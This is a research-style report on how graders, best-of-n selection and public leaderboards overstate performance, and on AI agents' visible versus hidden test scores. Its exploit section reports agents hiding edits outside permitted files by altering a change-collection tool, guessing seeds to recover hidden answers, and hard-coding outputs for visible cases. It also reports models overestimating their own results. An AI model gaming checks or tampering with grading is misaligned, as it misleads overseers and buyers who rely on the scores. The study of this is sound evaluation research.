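Reducing false passes is the most effective way to raise this ceiling. If the grader passed only 1% of wrong attempts, an attempt that passed would be correct 96% of the time. The ceiling is also lower for harder tasks. If 2% of attempts were correct and the grader still passed 10% of the wrong ones, an attempt that passed would be correct 17% of the time. Tests can easily produce false passes because they may miss unusual cases, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes.

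Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, extended this analysis to graders that give a range of scores to attempts that are either correct or wrong. If the buyer sets a pass mark, some share of correct attempts and some share of wrong ones will pass. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve) plots the first share against the second for every possible pass mark. They proved that this curve and the model's success rate on one attempt completely determine the accuracy of best-of-n selection on a given question.

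With a very large number of attempts, only the steepness of the curve at its starting point matters. That slope, *L*, is how many times more likely a correct attempt is than a wrong one to receive one of the very highest scores. If a share *p* of attempts is correct, accuracy approaches

*Lp*/(*Lp* + 1 − *p*)

In the pass/fail example, *L* is 100%/10% = 10 and *p* is 0.2, which gives 71% again. With two attempts, accuracy depends instead on the area under the whole curve, which is the chance that a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

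The results for a small *n* therefore don't predict those for a large one. Compare the pass/fail grader with one that gives 90% of correct attempts a higher score than any wrong attempt, but can't tell the other 10% from wrong ones. Both curves have an area of 0.95:

| Attempts | Accuracy with the pass/fail grader | Accuracy with the second grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 34% | 34% |
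| 4 | 52% | 56% |
| 8 | 66% | 80% |
| 16 | 71% | 96% |
| No limit | 71% | 100% |

A buyer who tested both graders on pairs of attempts would find no difference between them. Dorner and colleagues proved a more extreme version of this. If a grader's accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as *n* grows, then for any value of *n*, another grader could produce almost the same results up to that value and then approach either 0% or 100% accuracy.

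Accuracy can fall as *n* increases only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere. This happens when attempts in one score range are less likely to be correct than attempts in a lower range. Even with a concave curve, accuracy may stop improving as *n* increases.

Dorner and colleagues also studied *rejection sampling*, in which the buyer draws one attempt at a time and keeps the first that reaches a pass mark. With the pass/fail grader, this takes an average of 3.6 attempts and gives 71% accuracy. Picking the best of four gives only 52%, because all four fail 27% of the time. Rejection sampling saves attempts when an early one passes and uses more when the first few fail. For any concave curve, it is at least as accurate as best-of-n selection with the same average number of attempts. The two methods have the same limit, so rejection sampling can't overcome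 a grader's false passes. It is also slower than running all the attempts at once, and the buyer can't predict how many attempts a task will take.

In experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics questions, the theory closely predicted accuracy on individual questions. On one question, several AI graders gave almost the same results with up to three attempts and then diverged. Across GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter grader and a 32-billion-parameter one performed equally well with few attempts but clearly differed with more. Rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of attempts, but this advantage disappeared as the number grew.

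## How repeated scoring leads to overfitting on public leaderboards

A test set gives an unbiased score only to entries that do not depend on it. Once entrants use their scores to revise their next entries, those entries depend on the test set. An entrant who can submit repeatedly can combine the luck of many entries, whereas the winner's curse reflects the luck of a single entry.

Suppose the database firm runs a contest on predicting which queries will be slow, with 4,000 queries in the public part of the test set. A team changes its predictions for queries that arrive at night, and its public score rises by 0.2 percentage points, or eight queries. The change may be a real improvement, or it may just happen to suit those eight queries, but the team keeps it either way. After a hundred such decisions, the model contains many adjustments that suit only these 4,000 queries, so its public score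 overstates how well it would predict slow queries in new data.

The usual statistical guarantee covers entries that a team has fixed in advance. If it writes *k* entries before seeing any scores, and the public part has *n* items, the probability that at least one score is off by more than *ε* is at most

2*k* × e^(−2*ε*²*n*)

If a list of 1,000 entries is fixed before scoring on 4,000 test items, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of the entry's true accuracy. The formula adds up the chances of a large error across that list. A team that reacts to its scores has no fixed list, because a different test set would have produced different scores and led to different entries.

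### Climbing a leaderboard with random labels

Blum and Hardt showed how large the error can become with an attack that requires no training data and no knowledge of the subject. For a task with two possible labels, it works as follows:

1. Create *k* entries by tossing a coin for every label.
2. Submit them all and note their public scores.
3. Discard the entries that scored below 50%.
4. Build a final entry by giving each item the label that most of the remaining entries give it.

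With 4,000 public items, a random entry scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The entries kept after the third step average 50.6%, so each is slightly more likely than a coin toss to be right about any given public item. A majority vote among hundreds of them is right noticeably more often than a single entry.

The size of the gain follows from three approximations. A surviving entry is right about a public item with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√*n*. About *k*/2 entries survive. And if *m* independent voters are each right with probability 1/2 + *δ*, where *δ* is small, their majority is right with probability Φ(2*δ*√*m*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Together these give

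public accuracy of the final entry ≈ Φ(0.56 × √(*k*/*n*))

| Random entries submitted | Public score of the best one | Public score of the majority vote | Accuracy of the majority vote on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

The second column shows the winner's curse alone, which grows very slowly with the number of entries. The third shows the error an entrant can add by using the scores to build a new entry. Blum and Hardt proved that this error grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles it.

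They also simulated the attack on a test set of 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels are public. As the number of submissions grew, the final entry's public score climbed quickly. Its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%, because the scores contain no information about those labels and the entry's guesses for them remained random.

This entry would not win on the private score, but it would mislead everyone who relied on the public one. A team that did something similar by accident could choose the wrong entry for the final.

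Rounding scores gives little protection unless it is very coarse. The attack works even if each published score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items, and Kaggle typically rounded to five decimal places. Limiting submissions helps more. A team that made five submissions a day for 90 days could reach about 57.5% with 4,000 public items, but only 51.5% with 100,000.

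### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard, the *Ladder*, that publishes less information. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and the leaderboard then handles each submission in the same way:

1. It calculates the entry's public score but does not show it yet.
2. It compares that score with the best score it has shown the team so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, it rounds the score to the nearest step and shows it.
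4. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

The table follows one team through seven submissions with a step of one point:

| Submission | Actual public score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 71% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 71% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 72% |
| 4 | 70.1% | 72% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 72% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 75% |
| 7 | 75.4% | 75% |

The team learns that its third and sixth submissions were clear improvements. It can't tell that the second was slightly better than the first, or that the fourth was much worse than the third, so it can't exploit small differences in score.

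With a one-point step, the score shown can rise at most about 100 times, however many entries the team submits. This limits the number of different histories of feedback that the team could see. Each history leads to one fixed series of entries, so Blum and Hardt could apply the usual guarantee to every entry in every possible history. They proved that, with a suitable step size, the error in the best score shown is at most of the order of

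(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

For a public set of 4,000 items, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by only 13%. The √*k* error of an ordinary leaderboard would grow about 32-fold, unless it reached the maximum possible score first. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if the entrants fix all their entries in advance.

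The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. This restriction lets it avoid an earlier theoretical limit. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² entries that depend on earlier scores. The guarantee is also loose, since for 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions the expression above is about 0.16, or 16 percentage points, before any constant factor.

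A fixed step size can be hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates it from the entries. This version compares a team's new entry with its previous best item by item and requires an improvement of at least *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of items. With 4,000 items, the new entry must score about 0.35 percentage points higher if the two entries differ on 5% of items, and about 0.7 points higher if they differ on 20%, because chance can more easily produce a gap when more items differ.

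This version withstood the random-label attack in their simulation, even after they adapted the attack to keep only entries that raised the score shown. Each new record makes the next one less likely. Among 1,000 random entries, only about seven would set a record even if no margin were required, so the majority vote would combine about seven entries instead of 500.

Blum and Hardt also recalculated the leaderboards of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, using 1,785 submissions. The Ladder changed the order of only a few entries in the top ten. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so this shows that the Ladder would have done little harm, but not how much overfitting it prevents in practice.

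### An attack on the Ladder

A more patient attacker can still extract information from the Ladder if the test set is small. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a contest in which entrants predict a number from 1,000 features. They shuffled the answers so that no feature was really related to the answers. The data had only 120 samples, split into three roughly equal parts, which left about 40 for the public leaderboard.

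The attacker first submits 1,000 simple models, each using one feature, and notes which one last improved the displayed score. That model's feature must fit the public data fairly well by chance. The attacker then submits 999 models, each combining that feature with one of the others, again notes which one last improved the score, and keeps adding features this way.

After ten rounds, the model's error on the public leaderboard was about 0.4, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. Its expected error on the final data was close to 1. The Ladder had blocked a simpler attack that chose all the features after one round, but it failed to block this one because the attack needs only one useful piece of information from each round and builds on it in the next.

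A large contest would not meet the attack's two requirements. The attack needs nearly 10,000 submissions, which would take more than five years at five a day. It also needs a tiny test set, and with 40 public samples the Ladder's theoretical guarantee is too weak to be useful.

But many medical contests have very little data, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed a variant called LadderBoot. When an entry clears the margin, LadderBoot draws random samples from the public data, with replacement, and publishes the entry's average score on them instead of its actual score. The sampling adds noise, which makes it harder for an attacker to identify features that help only slightly. Fewer samples add more noise, which gives better protection but makes the score less useful to honest entrants.

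### Evidence from 120 Kaggle contests

Mathematicians have proved that adaptive overfitting can be severe, but large effects appear to be uncommon in ordinary contests between people. The best evidence comes from Roelofs and colleagues, who compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Overfitting to the public data should make entrants' public scores systematically higher than their private ones.

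Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. They first plotted public against private accuracy for every submission. The two rose together in every contest but one. Severe overfitting would have made the private scores level off while the public scores continued to rise.

They then looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. The differences were typically below one percentage point. In the Allstate contest on insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions, public accuracy was about a point too high among these top entries. In the speech recognition contest, it was too low by a similar amount. For comparison, the random-label attack would inflate the score by about 14 points if one attacker made 24,532 submissions on a two-label task with Allstate's 59,657 public items.

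The last and most sensitive test calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In most of the contests examined in detail, large gaps were more common than chance would predict. These gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern mild overfitting would produce. But the calculation treats submissions as if each had its own random split, although many entrants use similar models whose scores rise or fall together. With very large test sets, it also detects differences too small to matter.

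Five of the 34 contests had much higher public scores than private ones on average, and all five had unusual test data. Three had small test sets, of 300, 418 and 500 items. One of these used only 90 items for its public score, so the score of an entry with a true accuracy of 80% would typically be off by about four points by chance. In another contest, on brain recordings, the roughly 4,000 test items came from only seven people, and the organisers had not split them randomly.

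In the fifth contest, entrants had to identify the surface under a robot from its movements. The slope of the floor at some locations gave clues about the surface, and the organisers had put whole stretches of the recordings in either the public or the private part. Entrants could therefore do well on the public part by using clues that didn't help on the private part.

Roelofs and colleagues found similar problems in contests that used other metrics. The organisers of a contest on mapping brain connections supplied the public and private data in separate files, so everyone knew which data were private. In a contest on cancer treatment, a team found the original test data, including the labels, on a public website, so the organisers had to add a second stage with new data.

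Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for guarding against adaptive overfitting, but say that a reliable recommendation would require broader research. They also question whether limiting the reuse of test data helps much in practice. They can't settle this with their data, because Kaggle's entrants were already working under submission limits and knew that the private score would decide the winner.

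### Falling scores and reshuffled ranks

Kaggle users call a large change between the public and private rankings a *shake-up*. Chance can reorder a leaderboard even if nobody has used the scores to change or choose a submission, though users often blame overfitting for shake-ups.

Suppose 50 teams all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their public and private scores each differ from it by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The private ranking is then independent of the public one, so the public leader has a 2% chance of winning and will finish around the middle on average. The leader's score will fall by about 0.9 points on average because of the winner's curse, while the average score of all 50 teams will hardly change.

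A fall in the leader's score is therefore weak evidence of adaptive overfitting. The average gap across all submissions is more informative, as is comparing each team's first submission with its later ones. For this reason, Roelofs and colleagues studied scores instead of ranks.

Real leaderboards often have many teams that are hard to tell apart. Blum and Hardt took the top ten submissions on the public leaderboard of the photo quality contest and tested them on the private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

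Changed conditions can also cause a shake-up. Bönisch and Losaria describe M5, a contest on forecasting Walmart's sales. Many teams expected sales to rise in June, as in earlier years, so they multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. Sales did not follow that pattern in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, while others that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. A larger public sample from the same weeks would not have exposed the mistake, because the final period was different.

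Across all Kaggle contests, Bönisch and Losaria found that entrants' public and private scores differed by an average of 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. This figure includes improvements as well as falls, and differences due to chance or changed conditions, so it doesn't measure overfitting. In one contest on predicting stock prices, for example, the private scores came from trading that had not yet happened when entrants submitted their models.

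### Tuning on the test set

Researchers can measure the effect of reusing a test set more directly by training the same models with and without access to it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two of images or image-like signals and three of language. For each of 30 random splits of the data, they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how quickly the model learns. They compared the combination that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data.

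Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy for all 40 pairs of model and benchmark. The average gain was only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.7 to 1.6 points on the image-like signals and a task of recognising paraphrases. In most cases the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. In almost half the CIFAR-10 runs, access to the test set made no difference to accuracy because both methods picked the same settings or equally accurate ones.

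The eight models ranked the same under both methods on three benchmarks, and two neighbouring models swapped places on each of the other two. Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be able to report tuning on the test set openly. However, the rankings barely changed because every model's score rose by a similar amount. On the paraphrase task, if BERT-base alone had been tuned on the test set, it would have moved up from seventh to fifth.

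This experiment is a mild test of adaptive overfitting, because the 30 combinations were chosen at random, without using earlier scores. The inflation is therefore another example of the winner's curse. It could be larger if a researcher used each score to choose the next settings, or if a field reused the same test set for years.

Kooklan (2026) did react to the scores, and measured the effect in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*. The contest asked for three measurements of muscles in ultrasound images, with 103 images in the public part and 206 in the private part, and lower scores were better. Kooklan, who finished 69th out of 690 teams, compared how each of 65 changes to his entry affected its public and private scores.

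| Changes to the entry | Number | Number with the same direction of effect on both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Public effect of 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 |
| Public effect of 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 |
| Public effect below 0.003 | 21 | 12 |

Large effects on the public score usually carried over to the private score, but the smallest effects had the same direction on both not much more often than chance would predict. The last stage of the work was the least reliable, with only nine of 20 late corrections moving both scores in the same direction. The corrections that Kooklan kept improved his public score by 0.00921 but made his private score 0.00025 worse.

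He had also prepared an entry with simpler corrections in case his more complex entry overfit. The simpler entry did worse on the private data because he had tuned it on the same 103 images. This is only one entry in one contest, but it shows a common form of overfitting. The late changes wasted effort and made progress look better than it was, but they barely hurt the final result.

The same concern arose on a larger scale in ARC Prize, a contest for programs that solve visual puzzles. Over several years, it and earlier contests reportedly gave entrants about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles. With 100 times as many scores as puzzles, the general theory gives no useful guarantee against overfitting. The random-label attack would not work here, because each answer is a grid of coloured cells and a random grid is almost never right. But entrants could still have kept changes to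 their programs that happened to help with these 100 puzzles. Only tests on new puzzles could measure the extent of any overfitting.

### Why ordinary entrants overfit so little

Blum and Hardt suggested that careful entrants behave as if they were using the Ladder. If they build only on clear improvements in the public score, small changes can't influence their later entries. Kooklan's late corrections show what can happen otherwise.

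Another explanation, which Fregonara and colleagues take from Mania and colleagues (2019), is that models for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two entries are each right on 90% of 4,000 items. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 18% of the items, and chance would typically create a gap of about 0.7 points between their scores. If they disagreed on only 2%, the typical gap would be about 0.2 points. Chance therefore inflates the top score less when the entries are similar, and the same is true of similar prompts.

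The type of task may also affect overfitting. When there are many possible labels, a random guess is rarely right, and each score reveals less about the correct label for any one item. Most of the evidence for robustness comes from classification, and Fregonara and colleagues mention research suggesting that overfitting may be worse when entrants predict a number.

Limits on submissions also reduce overfitting, and the private ranking gives entrants a reason to distrust their public scores. Many entrants also test their models by training on one part of the training data and predicting the rest. In the M5 contest, models built this way held up better than those that relied on multipliers.

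### Leaderboards with several criteria

Some of these explanations may fail when a leaderboard ranks entries in more than one way. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards that score several criteria and let users decide how much weight to give each. In the database contest, for instance, one buyer might care mainly about reading data and another about writing it. Suppose a team submits three engines in this order, with lower scores better:

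| Engine | Reading | Writing | Average | Weighting for which it sets a new record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Any, as the first entry |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Equal weights |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Writing only |

A Ladder based on the average would reveal nothing about the third engine. A leaderboard that serves every buyer has to reveal that engine's score, because the engine is the best so far for anyone who cares only about writing. More criteria create more ways to be the best, so more submissions produce new information. Even an entrant who reacts only to clear records can receive a lot of feedback.

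Allouah and Duchi calculated how many test items a leaderboard needs to keep the best score accurate for every possible weighting of the scoring criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required number of items grows in proportion to log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log *k*, it grows in proportion to √*k* instead. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log *k* by 1.5 and √*k* by 10. The √*k* growth occurs even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and shows no scores.

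These results describe the worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four real benchmarks for language models. They chose two models with different strengths and created thousands of *routers*, each using a random rule to choose which model answered each question. They submitted the routers, then built a final one by majority vote among the rules that had scored well. The method resembles the random-label attack, except that each choice is between two models' answers instead of two labels.

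They compared two kinds of feedback. *Scalar feedback* showed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. *Pareto feedback* showed a router's scores on all the tasks unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each other benchmark. They repeated the attack 250 times. A *false winner* is a final router that beat or tied every original model on the reused test data but not on fresh data.

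| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

The score gap is the largest difference, at any point in an attack, between the best score shown and the best score on fresh data. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap, so the gap was smaller in nine attacks out of ten. No final router came first on fresh data in any trial.

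Pareto feedback was worse on every benchmark, but scalar feedback also produced false winners in about half the trials on average. This version of scalar feedback revealed any new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8% with scalar feedback but only to 67% with Pareto feedback. They also designed a version of the Ladder for several criteria. It adds noise and keeps an entry's scores only if they clearly improve on the best result under at least one weighting of the criteria.

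Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that a single combined score is a fragile basis for comparing methods, and they recommend using several. Allouah and Duchi's results give an organiser who follows this advice a reason to collect more test data or to publish detailed scores less often.

The attacks show that the weakness exists in real benchmarks, but ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal work on models leads to the same kind of overfitting. To find out, researchers would have to trace which scores influenced later models and check whether the resulting improvements also appear on fresh data. They can't use the Kaggle contests for this, because each contest ranked its entries by a single score.

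## Agents judged on visible cases and on hidden ones

A firm that runs an agent eight times has to choose an engine before customers use it, so it must rely on the tests it already has. To measure how well such choices turn out, Cole and colleagues used the same formula to score each finished piece of work on the cases the agent had been given and on the hidden cases.

They could do this for 21 of their 26 tasks. In four of the other five, the agent's work was a forecast for the hidden cases, so they could not score it on the provided ones. The fifth involved a program for graphics processors (GPUs), and the extra scoring would have cost too much. With fourteen models, this left 294 groups, each containing eight attempts by one model at one task.

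### How much selection gains

| Attempt the buyer uses | Average hidden score |
|---|---|
| One at random | 25.8 |
| The one with the highest development score | 32.2 |
| The one with the highest hidden score (oracle selection) | 38.0 |

Scores are scaled so that 0 matches the starting solution and 100 is the estimated best attainable result. Picking the attempt with the best development score gained 6.4 points over picking one at random (95% interval 5.1 to 7.6), about half of what oracle selection gained.

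The share stayed nearly the same, at 52 to 57%, for any number of attempts from two to eight. The normal model of a noisy grader predicts this if the correlation between score and true value is about 0.5.

Selection helped on average in 20 of the 21 tasks, but in 44 groups the attempt with the highest development score did worse on the hidden cases than the average attempt.

Cole and colleagues also tested some of the selected attempts on new cases. In an electric aircraft design task, scored from 0 to 1, attempts picked by development score beat random attempts by 0.167 on five new sets of simulated flights and by 0.200 on the original flights. In a concrete building design task, they beat random attempts by 0.101 on 16 new buildings. They also scored 0.030 higher on those buildings than the attempts that oracle selection had chosen using the original hidden buildings. Hidden scores contain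 errors too, so oracle selection is also subject to the winner's curse.

Agents also choose between versions of their work within a single run, because they decide which version to submit last. On the hidden cases, that last version scored on average less than 2 points below their best one. Choosing among a run's submissions by development score instead would have gained less than a point.

### Why selection can work when scores are too high

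Development scores were 17.6 points higher than hidden scores on average. This need not spoil the selection, because a buyer who picks the top scorer uses only the order of the scores. Suppose three engines have these scores:

| Engine | Hidden score | Development score if all are 20 points too high | Development score if the third is 55 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 50 | 50 |
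| Second | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Third | 20 | 40 | 75 |

In the third column, the buyer picks the best engine but expects it to score 60 instead of 40. In the last column, the buyer picks the worst engine because its score is inflated more than the others'. Whether inflation changes the buyer's choice therefore depends on how much it differs between attempts.

In practice, large gaps and poor rankings tended to occur together. Across the 21 tasks, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the share of the oracle gain that selection captured was −0.81. Some of the tasks show both the pattern and its exceptions:

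| Task | Development score minus hidden score | Share of the oracle gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate seismic waves quickly | 0.0 | 100% |
| Train a language model to solve chess puzzles | 0.1 | 99% |
| Design cheap concrete buildings | 3.1 | 74% |
| Design an electric aircraft | 13.2 | 83% |
| Rebuild machine parts from drawings | 19.3 | 68% |
| Speed up the MicroPython language | 25.1 | 19% |
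| Compress a log of database changes | 54.3 | 7% |
| Detect faults in unfamiliar machines | 66.9 | 0% |
| Fill cloud gaps in satellite images | 69.9 | 9% |

The chess puzzles that the agents could practise on came from the same source as the hidden ones, so a model that solved more practice puzzles also solved more hidden ones. In the fault detection task, the hidden cases came from different machines than the development cases. Every attempt got a perfect development score, so the scores could not rank the attempts.

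Development scores can be too high even when the visible and hidden cases are drawn in the same way. This happened on the database log task, where they were 54 points too high. Cole and colleagues read all eight of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at the task and found that the agent had mainly tested patterns its method already handled, not larger or unfamiliar workloads.

Giving agents the answers to the visible cases also raises their development scores, but doesn't necessarily change how the attempts rank. In the task on rebuilding machine parts, agents could compare their work with the correct parts. Their development scores were 19 points too high, but selection still captured 68% of the oracle gain.

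The results by domain were:

| Domain | Development score minus hidden score | Share of the oracle gain | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (8 tasks) | 20.1 | 34% | 4.9 |
| Scientific computing (3 tasks) | 22.4 | 48% | 2.9 |
| Machine learning (5 tasks) | 15.2 | 71% | 6.9 |
| Physical engineering (5 tasks) | 13.0 | 71% | 10.4 |

The share captured was lowest for software, largely because of false passes. Of 896 software attempts, 134 passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. A fast program that gives a wrong answer on an untested query can easily look like the best of eight attempts.

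For the database firm, the relevant task is OxiLite, a database task on which selection gained only 3.0 points, with an interval from −7.7 to 12.3, and captured 20% of the oracle gain. On another task, writing a fast engine for joins, selection gained 6.3 points and captured 52% of the oracle gain, although the interval again included zero.

The two scores can differ even if an agent did not overfit, because the hidden cases may be harder or may differ from the visible ones by design, as the unfamiliar machines did. Cole and colleagues checked this for the concrete buildings by scoring the best-known designs on both sets. The agents' gap was 0.107 larger than the gap for the best-known designs, on the 0-to-1 scale, and about half of this excess was related to building size.

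### One model with misleading scores

Gemini 4 Argon had an average gap of 35 points, while the other thirteen models had gaps of 10 to 22. Ranked by development score, it would have come fifth instead of eighth.

The difference was clearest in tasks that used computer-aided design (CAD) to rebuild objects. Argon came first on the visible parts in two of these tasks but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. Its best attempt at rebuilding parts from drawings copied two example parts perfectly, but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. On all three CAD tasks, picking Argon's attempt with the highest development score was no better than picking one at random. On three software tasks, the attempts picked this way scored zero on the hidden cases.

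Development scores still predicted the overall ranking of models well, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but that doesn't help a buyer who runs only Argon.

Cole and colleagues suggest that some agents might fit the provided cases so closely because their models were trained with rewards for passing visible tests. They did not test this explanation.

### Agents' forecasts of their own results

Cole and colleagues tested whether agents know that their development scores are too high and allow for it. They had each model read the log of each of its runs and forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by an average of 21 points. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the hidden score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time.

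The agents expected development scores to exceed hidden scores by only 5.5 points. Even agents that knew their development score overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points, close to the actual gap of 20.4 points between the two scores on those tasks. In about half the runs, the agent mentioned that its work might fail on new cases, but forecasts in those runs were just as optimistic as in the others.

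The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast captured 41% of the oracle gain, while picking by development score captured 50% on the same attempts.

More checking didn't help much either. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished pieces of work from two tasks and gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each one. They did this twice, once with a neutral instruction and once telling the agent to test every change against the current version and keep the original if nothing was better. Agents told to test their changes kept the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others, but the average hidden score was almost the same (a difference of −0.1 points, interval −1.8 to 1.7).

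Across these two groups, agents made their work worse on the hidden cases in 92 runs. In 80 of those runs, the development score stayed about the same or rose, so comparing versions on the provided cases would not have exposed the mistake. The agents needed different cases more than additional checks. In another task, for example, Opus built a data store but never tested it at full size with an unusually large first batch of a million rows.

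### One long run or two short ones

Extra attempts use time and money that the buyer could spend on one better attempt. Cole and colleagues compared the two uses in a randomised test on five tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A model had either one run with the full time limit or two separate runs with half the limit each, and after two runs it submitted the result with the higher development score. They repeated the comparison 48 times for each model on each task, making 1,440 runs in total.

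The single long run won by 5.7 points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). One short run scored 9.7 points less than a long one, and picking the better of two short runs recovered only 4.0 of those points. The results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Loss from halving the time | Points regained by picking the better run | Net loss | Net loss with oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a language model's context | 17.8 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
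| Design an aircraft | 14.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Design concrete buildings | 9.8 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Fill cloud gaps in satellite images | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
| Arrange a program's functions in memory | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 | −3.4 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. A negative loss means that the two short runs did better.)

On the first three tasks, even perfect selection among the short runs would not have made up for their shorter length. On the last two, the short runs tied with the long one and would have slightly beaten it with perfect selection, so a better grader might make short runs preferable there.

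A shorter time limit also changes how some agents work. Opus finished most of its eight-hour aircraft runs within four hours, but it scored 14.3 points lower when its limit was four hours. It read the limit early and used up its allowance of test flights faster when it had less time. Two short runs may therefore produce two hurried attempts, even if the agent never reaches the limit.

The test doesn't show that longer runs are always better. It did not compare one long run with eight much shorter ones, and extra time helps less towards the end of a run. Agents that spent another hour on finished work under the neutral instruction gained only half a point on average, with an interval that included zero.

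A buyer could also spend the money on a better model:

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Average score of one attempt | Cost of eight attempts | Best of eight with oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $105.08 | 54.6 | $841 | 68.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $52.12 | 41.2 | $417 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $38.65 | 39.0 | $309 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.37 | 12.4 | $11 | 23.4 |

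These scores cover all 26 tasks, and the costs exclude hardware. Eight attempts by Sol cost four times as much as one by Fable 5.2. With oracle selection, which always picks the best attempt, Sol's eight would score slightly higher than Fable's average for one attempt. A buyer who got only half of the oracle gain would score about 49, which is below that average. Eight attempts by DeepSeek cost much less than one by Sonnet 5.5, but even the best of them scored well below Sonnet's average.

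### Exploit attempts in the same runs

Cole and colleagues also looked for attempted exploits in all 2,912 runs on the 26 tasks. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each case that counted. An attempt counted only if the agent's commands made its purpose clear. Cole and colleagues found 38 such runs, or 1.3%, including some in which the agent later reversed the change or a safeguard blocked it.

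Some agents interfered with the grading. One model, Inkling, tried to hide edits outside the permitted files by altering a tool that collected its changes. This didn't help, because the grader used its own copies of the source and checking code. Sol tried to recover hidden answers by guessing the random seeds that generated them, but failed.

Other exploits used weaknesses in the task itself. In ten runs on one CAD task, agents returned stored copies of public example parts instead of building a converter that could handle new drawings. Six of these runs earned some reward, but three of the six scored no higher than the baseline. In seven of its eight attempts to speed up MicroPython, Argon wrote shortcuts for functions in the visible programs, and all seven attempts failed hidden checks.

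Eight exploits earned a reward before Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. The correction lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks. But the average is a poor guide to a buyer's risk when running one model on one task. Argon's attempts show that the same exploit can appear in almost all of a buyer's eight runs, so running the agent again may not produce an honest alternative.

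### Agents in past Kaggle contests

Researchers have found a similar selection problem in agents that build machine learning models. A common test is MLE-bench, in which agents enter past Kaggle contests and researchers compare their results with the human leaderboard. The agents usually set aside some of the training data for validation, try many models, and submit the one with the best validation score.

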